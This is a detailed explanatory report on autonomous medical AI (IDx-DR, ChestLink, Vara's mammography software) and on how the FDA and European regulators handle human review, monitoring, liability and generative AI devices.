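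Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exceeded their targets, 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although the confidence interval for sensitivity has a lower bound of 81.9%.

No eye doctors examined the trial's patients for comparison, so the trial did not show whether the software is better or worse than an ordinary eye examination. The FDA's case for the software was largely about access, because about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. Suppose 100 people in a town have more than mild retinopathy. If half of them see a specialist who never misses it, 50 cases are found. The software, offered to everyone at their usual clinic, would flag about 87. It would still do better as long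 as more than 50 of those 87 people went on to see a specialist.

The FDA also reasoned that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test could catch a case that the first one missed. The trial gives this some support. "More than mild" disease begins at level 35 on the trial's severity scale, and the software found everyone at level 43 or above, so its misses were mostly early disease.

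That reasoning fails for patients who already have symptoms or whose disease may progress quickly, and the FDA excluded them. The software isn't for pregnant women, because retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy. It also isn't for people who have blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, who have already been diagnosed with retinopathy, or who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. Everyone else still needs a complete eye examination at 40 and at 60, partly because the software doesn't look for other diseases such as glaucoma.

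### What happens to an unreadable photograph

About 4% of the patients in the trial got no result, even after repeated attempts. According to the label, the clinic should retest such a patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. The label also includes a warning that a patient who still gets no result after their pupils are dilated may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy.

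The software's error rates depend on how one counts the patients for whom it gives no result. The FDA summary lists 38 people with photographs of insufficient quality, 10 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. If the clinic refers all 38, the 10 count as detected and the other 28 as false alarms. Sensitivity then rises slightly to 88.0%, while specificity falls to 85.7%. Withholding a result therefore leads to some needless appointments but doesn't falsely reassure anyone, provided that the clinic makes the referral and the patient goes.

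Only 65% of patients had a complete set of four good photographs after the first attempt, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils.

### The special controls

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new category, the retinal diagnostic software device, with conditions that later products of this type also have to meet. It calls such conditions special controls. The text is in section 886.1100 of eCFR's *Title 21* (2026), and requires the following:

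1. The maker analyses what could go wrong in the software, including cyberattacks and wrong reports to patients, and specifies which images are good enough to use.
2. The maker tests the software on patients under the expected conditions of use. It reports sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive and negative results that are correct, all with confidence intervals. It also measures how much results vary between operators and cameras.
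3. Users get a training programme in taking good photographs.
4. The maker tests whether the training works.
5. A written protocol defines how large a technical change has to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
6. The label describes the trial and its results, and warns that the software screens only for its listed disease and that follow-up care is critical.

The second condition led to a small experiment in which three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras of the same model. The software gave 23 of the 24 the same answer every time it could read the images. This suggests that the result depends little on the operator, but it also means that repeating the test the same afternoon would rarely correct a mistake. Repeating it a year later helps mainly because the disease has had time to get worse.

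IDx-DR may also be used with only one camera, the Topcon NW400. This restriction is a crude but effective way to avoid a problem with mammography systems, which have needed a separate threshold for each make of scanner.

Almost all of these conditions apply before a clinic starts using the software. None requires the maker or the clinic to keep measuring accuracy afterwards, or to have an eye specialist check a sample of the negative results. General FDA rules on reporting injuries and malfunctions still apply, but a clinic can report a missed case only if it learns of it.

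The FDA reviews software updates that are large enough. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) describes one that replaced the part of the software that checks image quality. The company ran the new version on images from 850 people in the original trial. Sensitivity and specificity hardly changed, and the share of patients who got a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but doesn't show how either performs on patients seen since 2018.

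The FDA cleared a competing product, EyeArt, under the same regulation in August 2020 (Innolitics, 2020). For skin cancer, the British company Skin Analytics developed DERM, which assesses magnified photographs of moles and other lesions and is meant to clear harmless ones without a dermatologist.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a European certificate in March 2022. Its intended use, quoted in Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, allows it to report an X-ray without a radiologist seeing the image only if it classifies the X-ray, with high confidence, as having no finding that anyone needs to act on. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist.

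The certificate puts ChestLink in Class IIb, the second-highest EU risk class. Software belongs in the highest class if a decision based on it could cause death, and a missed lung cancer can kill. Hardian Health, a consultancy with no ties to Oxipit, could only guess at how the company argued for the lower class. Oxipit may have argued that an X-ray that would otherwise wait months for a report can't have been urgent.

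Oxipit requires a hospital to introduce ChestLink in stages. First, the company runs it on the hospital's old X-rays to see what share it could report. Next, ChestLink writes reports that radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff check. After that, it reports alone. The first two stages resemble a silent trial followed by a period of supervision, and they should catch a badly set threshold before it affects any patient.

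Oxipit's chief executive said in *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* that a sensitivity of 99% had led to "zero clinically relevant errors" in pilots that processed more than 500,000 X-rays. The company did not explain how anyone had checked for such errors, and Hardian Health noted at the time that nobody had published a peer-reviewed study of the product.

Two months later, *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) reported a test of ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays of adults in primary care in Oulu, Finland. The software cleared 1,701 of them, about 18% of the total workload. The researchers counted nine of those as misses: four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint shadows in the lungs and one small collection of fluid. That gives a sensitivity of 99.8%. The software cleared 36.4% of the normal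 X-rays.

The figure of nine misses depends on a second reading. The original radiologists had reported something abnormal in 156 of the cleared X-rays, about one in eleven. Two radiologists on the research team re-read these and judged that 147 showed only insignificant findings, such as healed rib fractures or slight thickening of the lung's lining. They may well have been right, since a doctor in primary care wouldn't act on an old rib fracture. But counting all 156 as misses would lower sensitivity to about 97%. The team re-read only the cleared X-rays in which a radiologist had reported an abnormality, so one that both the AI and the radiologist had missed would count as a correct result. One of the five authors worked for Oxipit.

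Plesner, Müller and colleagues in Denmark independently tested ChestLink on 1,529 patients from emergency departments and clinics. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* compares it with the radiologists' own reports. AuntMinnie quotes a researcher who said they couldn't find one X-ray on which ChestLink had made a major mistake.

A later study from the same group found that an AI tool made more critical misses than radiologists even when its overall sensitivity was about the same. The radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 87.2% for X-rays with significant findings. When the researchers set the tool's threshold to roughly match that, 2.2% of its results were critical misses, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive. Plesner explained that radiologists know why the doctor ordered the X-ray, while the software doesn't. He concluded that software that reports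 alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe.

That is possible, at a price. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three stricter thresholds:

| Significant X-rays missed | Normal X-rays cleared |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

Going from the first row to the second nearly doubles the number of normal X-rays the tool clears but multiplies its misses by ten. Moving to the third row adds few cleared X-rays and doubles the misses. Even the strictest threshold would save some work. According to RSNA, Plesner thought software could report more than 20% of all the X-rays with fewer relevant errors than radiologists make now. But the study used old X-rays, and he wanted the software tested in a working hospital before widespread use.

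The amount of work saved also depends on how many X-rays are normal. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, the software could identify half of the normal X-rays, but only 29% of all X-rays were normal, so this was about 15% of the workload.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that "normal" has no agreed definition. Some studies count only a perfect X-ray as normal, while others allow old or minor changes. A correct report of "normal" can also mislead. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray shows nothing, and a radiologist who reads the request might recommend one. Nash and colleagues, who include several British radiologists, think software like ChestLink could help the NHS fairly soon, but British radiation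 rules currently require a human to sign the report.

### Normal mammograms

On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a Class IIb certificate that lets its software report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist reads every examination that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal, according to Business Wire's *Vara Receives World-First CE Certification for Autonomous AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026). The certificate covers organised screening, so it excludes women who come to a clinic with a lump or another symptom. A year earlier, Vara had obtained a certificate for its software to act as an independent second reader.

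The company attributes the new certificate mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets the threshold at each site and tracks changes in the mammography machines, system faults, daily performance signals, and the recall and cancer detection rates. If these go outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. On the company's website, chief executive Jonas Muff compared it to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilot (Vara). The announcements don't include the limits or how long a site has to be outside them before radiologists take over.

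Vara says its earlier research supports the certificate, citing PRAIM, a German study in which radiologists chose when to use the AI. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* objects that PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, so radiologists read even the examinations that the software had tagged as normal. The study therefore tested a different way of working from the one the certificate covers. MedTech Dive notes that Vara also funded the study.

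The closest published test of the certified arrangement is an older study from 2022, which Ridley describes in *Radiologists and AI*. Vara and two medical centres applied the decision-referral rule to past mammograms from eight German screening sites, with the software reporting the examinations that were very likely normal. The researchers found that combining software and radiologists in this way could improve accuracy and reduce workload. Because the mammograms were old, the results did not affect any woman's care.

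The certificate may still be sound. An independent body must have assessed the product, and it may have seen evidence that the public hasn't. But Vara has not named that body, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

No screening programme appears to permit this use yet. Germany, where Vara does most of its business, still requires two doctors to read each mammogram independently, according to DocCheck. England also requires two readers. In November 2026 it was only starting a trial of AI-assisted screening with nearly 700,000 women (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)). Muff wrote that programmes wouldn't adopt autonomous reporting "tomorrow", but he hopes guideline committees will start to consider it now that a certified product exists.

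Radiologists' societies don't appear to have responded publicly to the certificate, but their views on related questions suggest caution. The European Society of Breast Imaging's 2025 recommendations kept radiologists in charge, and the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the English trial while warning that it wouldn't fix the shortage of radiologists (*Real potential but not a quick fix*). Nash and colleagues cite a survey by the college in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

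### Who is liable?

When a doctor uses AI as an aid and makes the final decision, most legal experts hold the doctor responsible, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. No doctor makes that decision when a system reports a result autonomously.

The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, says in a commentary, *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, that it has accepted liability for its software's performance and that the American Medical Association's policy requires this. But the association is a professional body and can't bind manufacturers. *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use in screening* describes its position as a recommendation that developers accept liability for misdiagnosis by autonomous systems and carry insurance.

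*Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* summarises a proposal for dividing liability by Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, and his colleagues. The maker would be liable if the clinic used the software properly and on the patients it was meant for; otherwise, the clinic would be liable. For example, the maker would pay if an eligible patient with clear photographs got a false negative, but the clinic would pay if it had screened a pregnant woman or failed to pass on a positive result.

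Liability is less clear in the European cases. EU law requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, but a certificate doesn't determine who pays for a particular error. Hardian Health could "only assume" that Oxipit was ready to take full responsibility. Nash and colleagues report that some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, and they expect court cases to help settle the question.

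A patient may also struggle to prove that there was an error. If a cancer appears two years after the software cleared a mammogram, experts can re-examine the image, but they will already know that the woman had cancer. In the Swiss review of interval cancers, reviewers who didn't know about the cancer often disagreed about whether anything was visible. With double reading, the file at least contains two opinions from the time of the screen.

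### Which failures do the safeguards catch?

Here is what replaced a doctor's review of each case:

| | IDx-DR | ChestLink | Vara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients left out | Pregnant women, people with eye symptoms or earlier treatment | Under-18s | Women with symptoms |
| If positive or unsure | Eye specialist, or a new photograph | Radiologist | At least one radiologist |
| Protection against changed equipment | One approved camera | Local audit and supervised period | Continuous monitoring |
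| Known misses among negative results | 25 of 581 | 9 of 1,701 | 45 of 262,055 |

The last row comes from the IDx-DR trial, the Finnish study and PRAIM, and its three figures measure different things. For Vara, the 45 cancers are those radiologists found in examinations tagged as normal, so any they also missed are left out. The IDx-DR trial deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes, who are more likely to have retinopathy. If only 10% of patients had it, about one negative result in 65 would be wrong instead of one in 23. Even then, IDx-DR, which has the longest record of authorised use, would be wrong more often than the other two systems when it clears a patient. The FDA could accept that because early retinopathy usually leaves time for another test.

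Referring positives for review deals well with false alarms, and allowing the software to refuse images deals with those it can recognise as unusable. Neither helps a patient whom the software confidently but wrongly clears, as happened with some of the fractures at Stanford.

Monitoring can catch such errors if they come from a sudden change that affects many patients. The sites in PRAIM each screened about 23,000 women a year, or roughly 440 a week, and the software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. Suppose a new scanner lowered the scores and so raised that share to 67%. The site would clear about 295 women a week instead of 250, far more than chance would explain, and tracking this number would reveal the change within a week or two.

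A gradual loss of sensitivity is much harder to see. At PRAIM's detection rate with AI, such a site would find about 155 cancers a year. If the software began clearing one in ten of those women by mistake, the site would find about 140. But chance alone commonly shifts a yearly count of this size by about 12, so even a full year's results might not cross a sensible limit. A tighter limit would repeatedly send sites back to full reading when nothing was wrong.

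The software could also miss a particular type of cancer at a steady rate from the first day. Monitoring would not detect this, because the site's figures would never change. Based on PRAIM's figures, a site of this size would clear about two women a year whose cancers a radiologist would have found. Even if the misses doubled, the site would have trouble noticing, because nobody reads the images.

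Two missed cancers a year at one site would add up across a country. The Next Web found that Vara reported more than 250,000 screenings a month in one document and more than 150,000 in another. If the software handled all of those screenings autonomously, about 175 to 290 women a year would have a cancer missed that a radiologist would have found at that screening. But radiologists would also no longer recall the many healthy women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal.

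Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software clears, to replace the audits that hospitals lose when no human writes a report. This would find ordinary misses on chest X-rays. A hospital that cleared 10,000 X-rays a year and re-read 500 of them would expect to find two or three misses at the Finnish rate. Most would be trivial, like a slightly enlarged heart. The Finnish study found no critical misses among 1,701 cleared X-rays, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as one in 570. This hospital could therefore have up to 18 critical misses a year, and the sample would find fewer than one of them on average.

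Disease missed at screening would be found later. A patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears should be tested again in 12 months, and a woman in Germany gets her next mammogram after two years unless she notices a lump first. A screening programme could eventually count these misses by matching its records with later cancer diagnoses. Patients who have a chest X-ray usually have no repeat scheduled. If the software misses a small tumour, the patient may come back only when the symptoms persist, and the doctor who sees them will have a report on file that the lungs were normal.

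## What has the FDA required of medical AI in the United States?

When a doctor has to check an AI system's output, the requirement usually comes from the product's intended use, which is the manufacturer's legal statement of what the software does, for whom, and who acts on its output. US device law has no general rule requiring that check. If a company says its software helps radiologists find fractures, the FDA reviews it on the assumption that a radiologist will read every X-ray. The company can't sell it as a replacement for the radiologist without submitting it to the FDA again.

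The FDA regulates what companies sell, but mostly not how doctors practise medicine. A radiologist who accepts every result from the software without looking at the image might be liable for malpractice, but the software would still be authorised.

### Four jobs for one network

A company could sell the same neural network for several jobs, and each would need different evidence:

| Job | What the software does | What the clinician does | Main evidence |
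| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | Moves suspicious scans up the worklist or sends an alert | Reads every scan, flagged or not | The software's accuracy alone, and signs that it speeds up care |
| Detection | Marks suspicious places on the image | Reads the whole image and decides | A reader study with and without the marks |
| Characterisation | Rates a finding, such as how likely a lump is to be cancer | Makes the diagnosis | A reader study with and without the rating |
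| Autonomous diagnosis | Gives the result itself | Follows up positive and unclear results | A trial on patients in the intended setting |

Some products combine detection and characterisation. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, is an example of autonomous diagnosis.

The FDA authorised an early triage product, Viz.AI's ContaCT, in February 2018. It checks CT scans of the brain for blocked arteries and alerts a stroke specialist if it finds a suspected one. The company compared it with two neuroradiologists on 300 scans and showed that the alert could reach the specialist sooner than the usual process did. Under the rule for this category, triage software may not remove a scan from the queue or mark a location on the image, so the radiologist still has to search the whole image. If the software misses a stroke, the scan should therefore still be read, but without priority. However, other scans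 wait longer when flagged ones are moved ahead of them, so on a busy night a patient whose stroke the software missed could wait longer than they would have without it.

OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised in May 2018, marks wrist fractures on X-rays. Its maker had 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software, and they did better with it.

Unlike a comparison of AI against doctors, a reader study of this kind tests the doctor and the software together, but it can still hide automation bias. Suppose doctors working alone find 80 of 100 fractures, including eight of the ten that the software misses. With the software, they find 85 of the 90 it marks but only four of the ten it misses. Their sensitivity rises from 80% to 89%, even though they now overlook six of the software's misses instead of two. A regulator would see this only by asking for separate results on those ten fractures.

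### The 510(k) and De Novo routes

Most AI devices reach the US market under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company picks a device already on the market, called a predicate, and shows that its product is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions and testing shows that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

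A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA reviews the device on its own merits and writes special controls for the whole category. Later products can use that device as their predicate. ContaCT, OsteoDetect and IDx-DR took this route. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms was in that group until 2020, when the FDA moved it down a class.

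The intended use therefore determines who has to read the image and limits which older products a company can cite as a comparison. A company can't get 510(k) clearance for a system that reports on mammograms without a radiologist by comparing it with one that marks mammograms for a radiologist.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that include AI, according to MedTech Dive. When the total was about 1,000, over 75% were radiology devices, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Testimony to FDA DHAC on GenAI Oversight*.

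In a letter of 1 April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from the 510(k) requirement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. A petitioner had requested the exemption in October 2025. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release. Some in the industry think reviewing each new product has become a waste of effort because so many similar ones have been cleared, but the FDA said earlier clearances didn't remove the need for review. It also refused to rely on manufacturers' own monitoring plans instead.

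The Adelaide hip system's failure at Stanford is a good argument for that refusal. If software that works in one hospital can fail in another, a product's resemblance to one that works is weak evidence that it will work too. (A 510(k) review doesn't guarantee that anyone will find such a problem either, since the company may not have tested the software at a hospital like Stanford.)

### When decision-support software is exempt

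Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains. Scheduling and billing tools normally fall outside that definition. In 2016 Congress also exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
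- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, which rules out software for patients.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads a patient's medication list, warns of a drug interaction and shows the guideline behind the warning could qualify as non-device software. The hip-fracture system couldn't, even if it explained its results clearly, because it analyses an image. Nearly all the systems in the earlier sections are devices for the same reason.

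The FDA updated its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). The new version is more permissive towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exclusion of image analysis is in the statute, so guidance can't remove it.

Under the exemption, a doctor's ability to check the software substitutes for a check by the FDA. This makes sense for a drug interaction, which a doctor can look up in a minute, but less sense when a doctor has forty recommendations to get through in a morning. The legal test is whether the doctor could review the reasoning, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that people often follow wrong advice even when they have the evidence in front of them.

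### A physician has to read every mammogram

Whether human review is required generally depends on the product, but mammography is the main exception. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and the FDA's regulations, a qualified physician must interpret every mammogram, and the report must name that physician. The clinic is responsible for meeting these requirements, so they apply regardless of how the software is labeled. The US requires only one physician to read each mammogram, while England and Germany require two.

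The qualifications include a medical licence, specialist training and practice. A physician must normally have interpreted at least 960 mammograms in the previous two years. Even at the English screening detection rate of nine per 1,000, only about nine of those would lead to a cancer being found, which gives the physician few examples for learning what cancer looks like.

A US clinic therefore couldn't let Vara's software clear mammograms alone, even if the FDA authorised the product. The software's new European certificate does allow this use. Because the Act itself requires a physician, the FDA probably couldn't drop the requirement unless Congress changed the law.

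The same regulations require a routine audit of outcomes, which most hospitals don't have for AI. A clinic has to follow up every positive mammogram and compare the physician's report with the pathology results. If it learns that a patient has since developed breast cancer, it has to review her earlier mammograms. The audit covers the physician's decisions, so it wouldn't necessarily show what the software had advised, but a clinic that stored the AI's output could easily add it. There is no comparable federal audit for chest X-rays or hip fractures.

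### Reports and recalls after release

A manufacturer has to tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device it sells may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. Hospitals also have to report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors don't. If the manufacturer finds a serious fault, it can recall the device, which for software often means sending out a corrected version.

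In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. This is some evidence that problems get past premarket review and come to light soon afterwards. But the devices include scanners and monitors in which AI is only one component, so a recall may have nothing to do with the AI.

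Adverse-event reports contain even less about wrong outputs. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues read 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and 2021. In 82% of the reports, the problem was with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, and 16% involved actual harm. Only 7% described mistakes in how people used the device, but these reports were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of faults in the device.

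Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports on devices with AI in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that 108 might involve the AI and that another 148, about a third, contained too little information to tell. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) counted 943 reports for 823 cleared devices over more than a decade, nearly all of them about a handful of products.

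The other 800 or so devices may fail more often than is reported, because several things have to happen before a missed cancer becomes a report. Someone has to find the cancer, perhaps two years later and at another hospital. Someone has to look at the old mammogram and see that the cancer was visible. They also have to know that software was involved, which the radiologist's report may not mention, and blame the software even though a radiologist also cleared the image. Then they have to decide that the miss counts as a malfunction. FDA rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. An AI with a stated sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss one cancer in ten, so it may miss a cancer while performing as described.

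The FDA's reporting system was built for devices that break in ways users can easily see, such as a cracked pump or a frozen screen. When an AI wrongly reports "no fracture," the result looks the same as a correct one, so users may not realize there is an error to report.

### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to its software. This discourages improvements, because retraining a network on images from a new scanner could require another submission. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

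The first such plans date from 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under the current guidance, from August 2025, companies should define how far a model may change without a new submission. The FDA also expects companies to notify users and monitor for drift across hospitals and patient groups, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

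A plan for a hip-fracture system might allow retraining once a year if sensitivity on a fixed set of test images stays above 95% and specificity above 97%. The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so a company couldn't use it to turn a triage product into one that issues reports on its own.

If a plan's tests are based on averages, an update could pass them all and still miss cancers that the old version flagged. The new version of Transpara, for example, flagged more screen-detected cancers overall but did not flag 11 that the old one had. A plan could also require someone to review each case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

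### Radiology reports drafted by AI

All of these rules suit software with a limited set of answers, such as a score or a mark on an image. Generative AI produces text or images, and can give a different answer each time. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given its breakthrough designation to two generative AI products in development, one from Aidoc and one from a subsidiary of the US radiology group Radiology Partners. Both would interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. The designation gives a company more contact with the agency and priority in review, but does not authorise the sale of the product.

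AI-drafted reports are meant to be reviewed by a radiologist before they become final. After a 2024 meeting, the American College of Radiology told the FDA that it expected tools that draft reports for radiologists to count as radiology devices. As long as the intended use includes that review, the human safeguard is the same as for software that marks an image, but the radiologist's task is different. A radiologist checking a mark has one place to look at, while a draft paragraph may describe a dozen structures as normal, and if it omits a finding, there is no text to check. Tests of these products should therefore count how often radiologists notice a finding that the draft leaves out.

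Whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device depends on what counts as one. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. Innolitics, a consultancy for device companies, points to UpDoc, which uses a language model to talk to patients and which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the language model may not be making the medical decisions. This could explain the disagreement.

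### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. The FDA's introductory web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper proposes no change in policy and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

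The FDA's discussion paper would grade risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives advice. When software acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

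The FDA would look at what an output does, whatever its wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive. The FDA would count sending too many people to hospital as an error, as well as sending too few.

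This grid assigns a product a lower risk if a clinician supervises it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when there is less oversight. But supervision lowers the risk only if the supervisor catches a fair share of the errors, and the studies of radiologists show how much that share varies. Regulators could reasonably require a company to measure it before claiming a lower risk.

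Covington notes that the grid also doesn't specify how much evidence each part would require, or how the parts relate to the FDA's three existing device classes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for worked examples and warns that companies might design products to fall just inside a category with lighter requirements. It also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. The paper does so because patients often can't check the output.

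### Testing software like a trainee doctor

Regulators have usually tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. For generative devices, according to the paper, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA is considering something similar to how medicine assesses doctors, who aren't tested on every possible patient but take exams, then practice under supervision, and then undergo periodic checks.

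The exams would be benchmarks, large sets of test cases that can be run without patients. Innolitics lists ten abilities they could cover, including recognising an emergency, staying within the product's purpose, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving the same answer when someone rephrases the question. Another is communication, which includes whether the software encourages automation bias. The company would have to test the finished product, because a good score for the underlying language model wouldn't be enough.

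Clinical confirmation would follow, at a level that depends on the risk:

1. The company runs the software on past patients' data.
2. It runs a silent trial on current patients.
3. Actors play patients with scripted conditions.
4. Clinicians judge the software's output on real cases.
5. The company runs a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Where a question has no single right answer, the standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. A system that did better than 61% of the 101 radiologists in the mammography reader study would meet the median standard but might not meet the consensus standard.

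One weakness of the comparison with doctors is that exams work for people partly because human abilities are correlated. A doctor who can diagnose a subtle hip fracture can be trusted to notice a badly displaced one, so the examiner needn't test for it. The Adelaide system found nearly all the fractures in its test but missed a glaring one. An examiner can therefore infer less from software's high score on a sample of hard questions than from a person's. For a related reason, the Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to drop the language of "competency" and test each product on the tasks it is meant to perform. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for existing kinds of testing, and that the paper doesn't address the harder problem of how a company should set the pass mark.

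### Could monitoring make up for less testing?

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The company might rerun the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper and has lobbied for it since 2024. (It also sells testing and regulatory services to the companies that would benefit.)

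The argument for monitoring products after release is that a premarket study tests only one version on one group of patients, and is expensive enough to bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers the patients who use the product, continues when the software changes, and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The evidence on distribution shift supports much of this. For example, errors in Google's mammography thresholds appeared only when the system ran live in London.

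But monitoring after release can detect a failure only after it has happened. Suppose a product gives one patient in 500 a dangerously wrong answer. A premarket test on 300 patients would have a 55% chance of including no such case. After release, 50,000 people a month use the product, and clinicians review a random 1,000 of its answers. They would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one dangerous error in the first month, but by the end of that month about 100 patients would have received one. A silent trial like the one in London provides many of the benefits of monitoring before the product is released, without putting patients at risk.

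The calculation also depends on a reviewer recognising the error straight away. That may be possible with a wrong insulin dose, but it is much less likely with a cancer missed on a mammogram, which may not be discovered for years. The trade looks best for products whose mistakes are quick to recognise and easy to reverse.

In an April 2026 letter, the FDA cited the limits of postmarket monitoring when it refused a petition to exempt some radiology software from premarket review. That refusal is compatible with the discussion paper, which would only relax premarket review. Lenz reports, however, that the FDA's device centre has long had a policy of accepting less evidence before a product is marketed in return for more afterwards, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. She also thinks that new monitoring duties might need new legal powers. Without them, the agency could give up premarket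 evidence and be unable to require it later.

Some companies may not want new monitoring requirements. Healthcare Dive reports that when the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed new prescriptive requirements and said existing quality rules were sufficient. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working, but says that in her experience this doesn't always happen.

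The FDA is already trying a small version of the trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts selected companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. The results should show whether companies deliver useful data once their products are in use.

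Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026, after more than 500 people and organisations had responded with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that hospital and doctors' groups want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of their devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. US states license doctors, so software that passes an exam and then practises alone might be regulated by neither the states nor the FDA.

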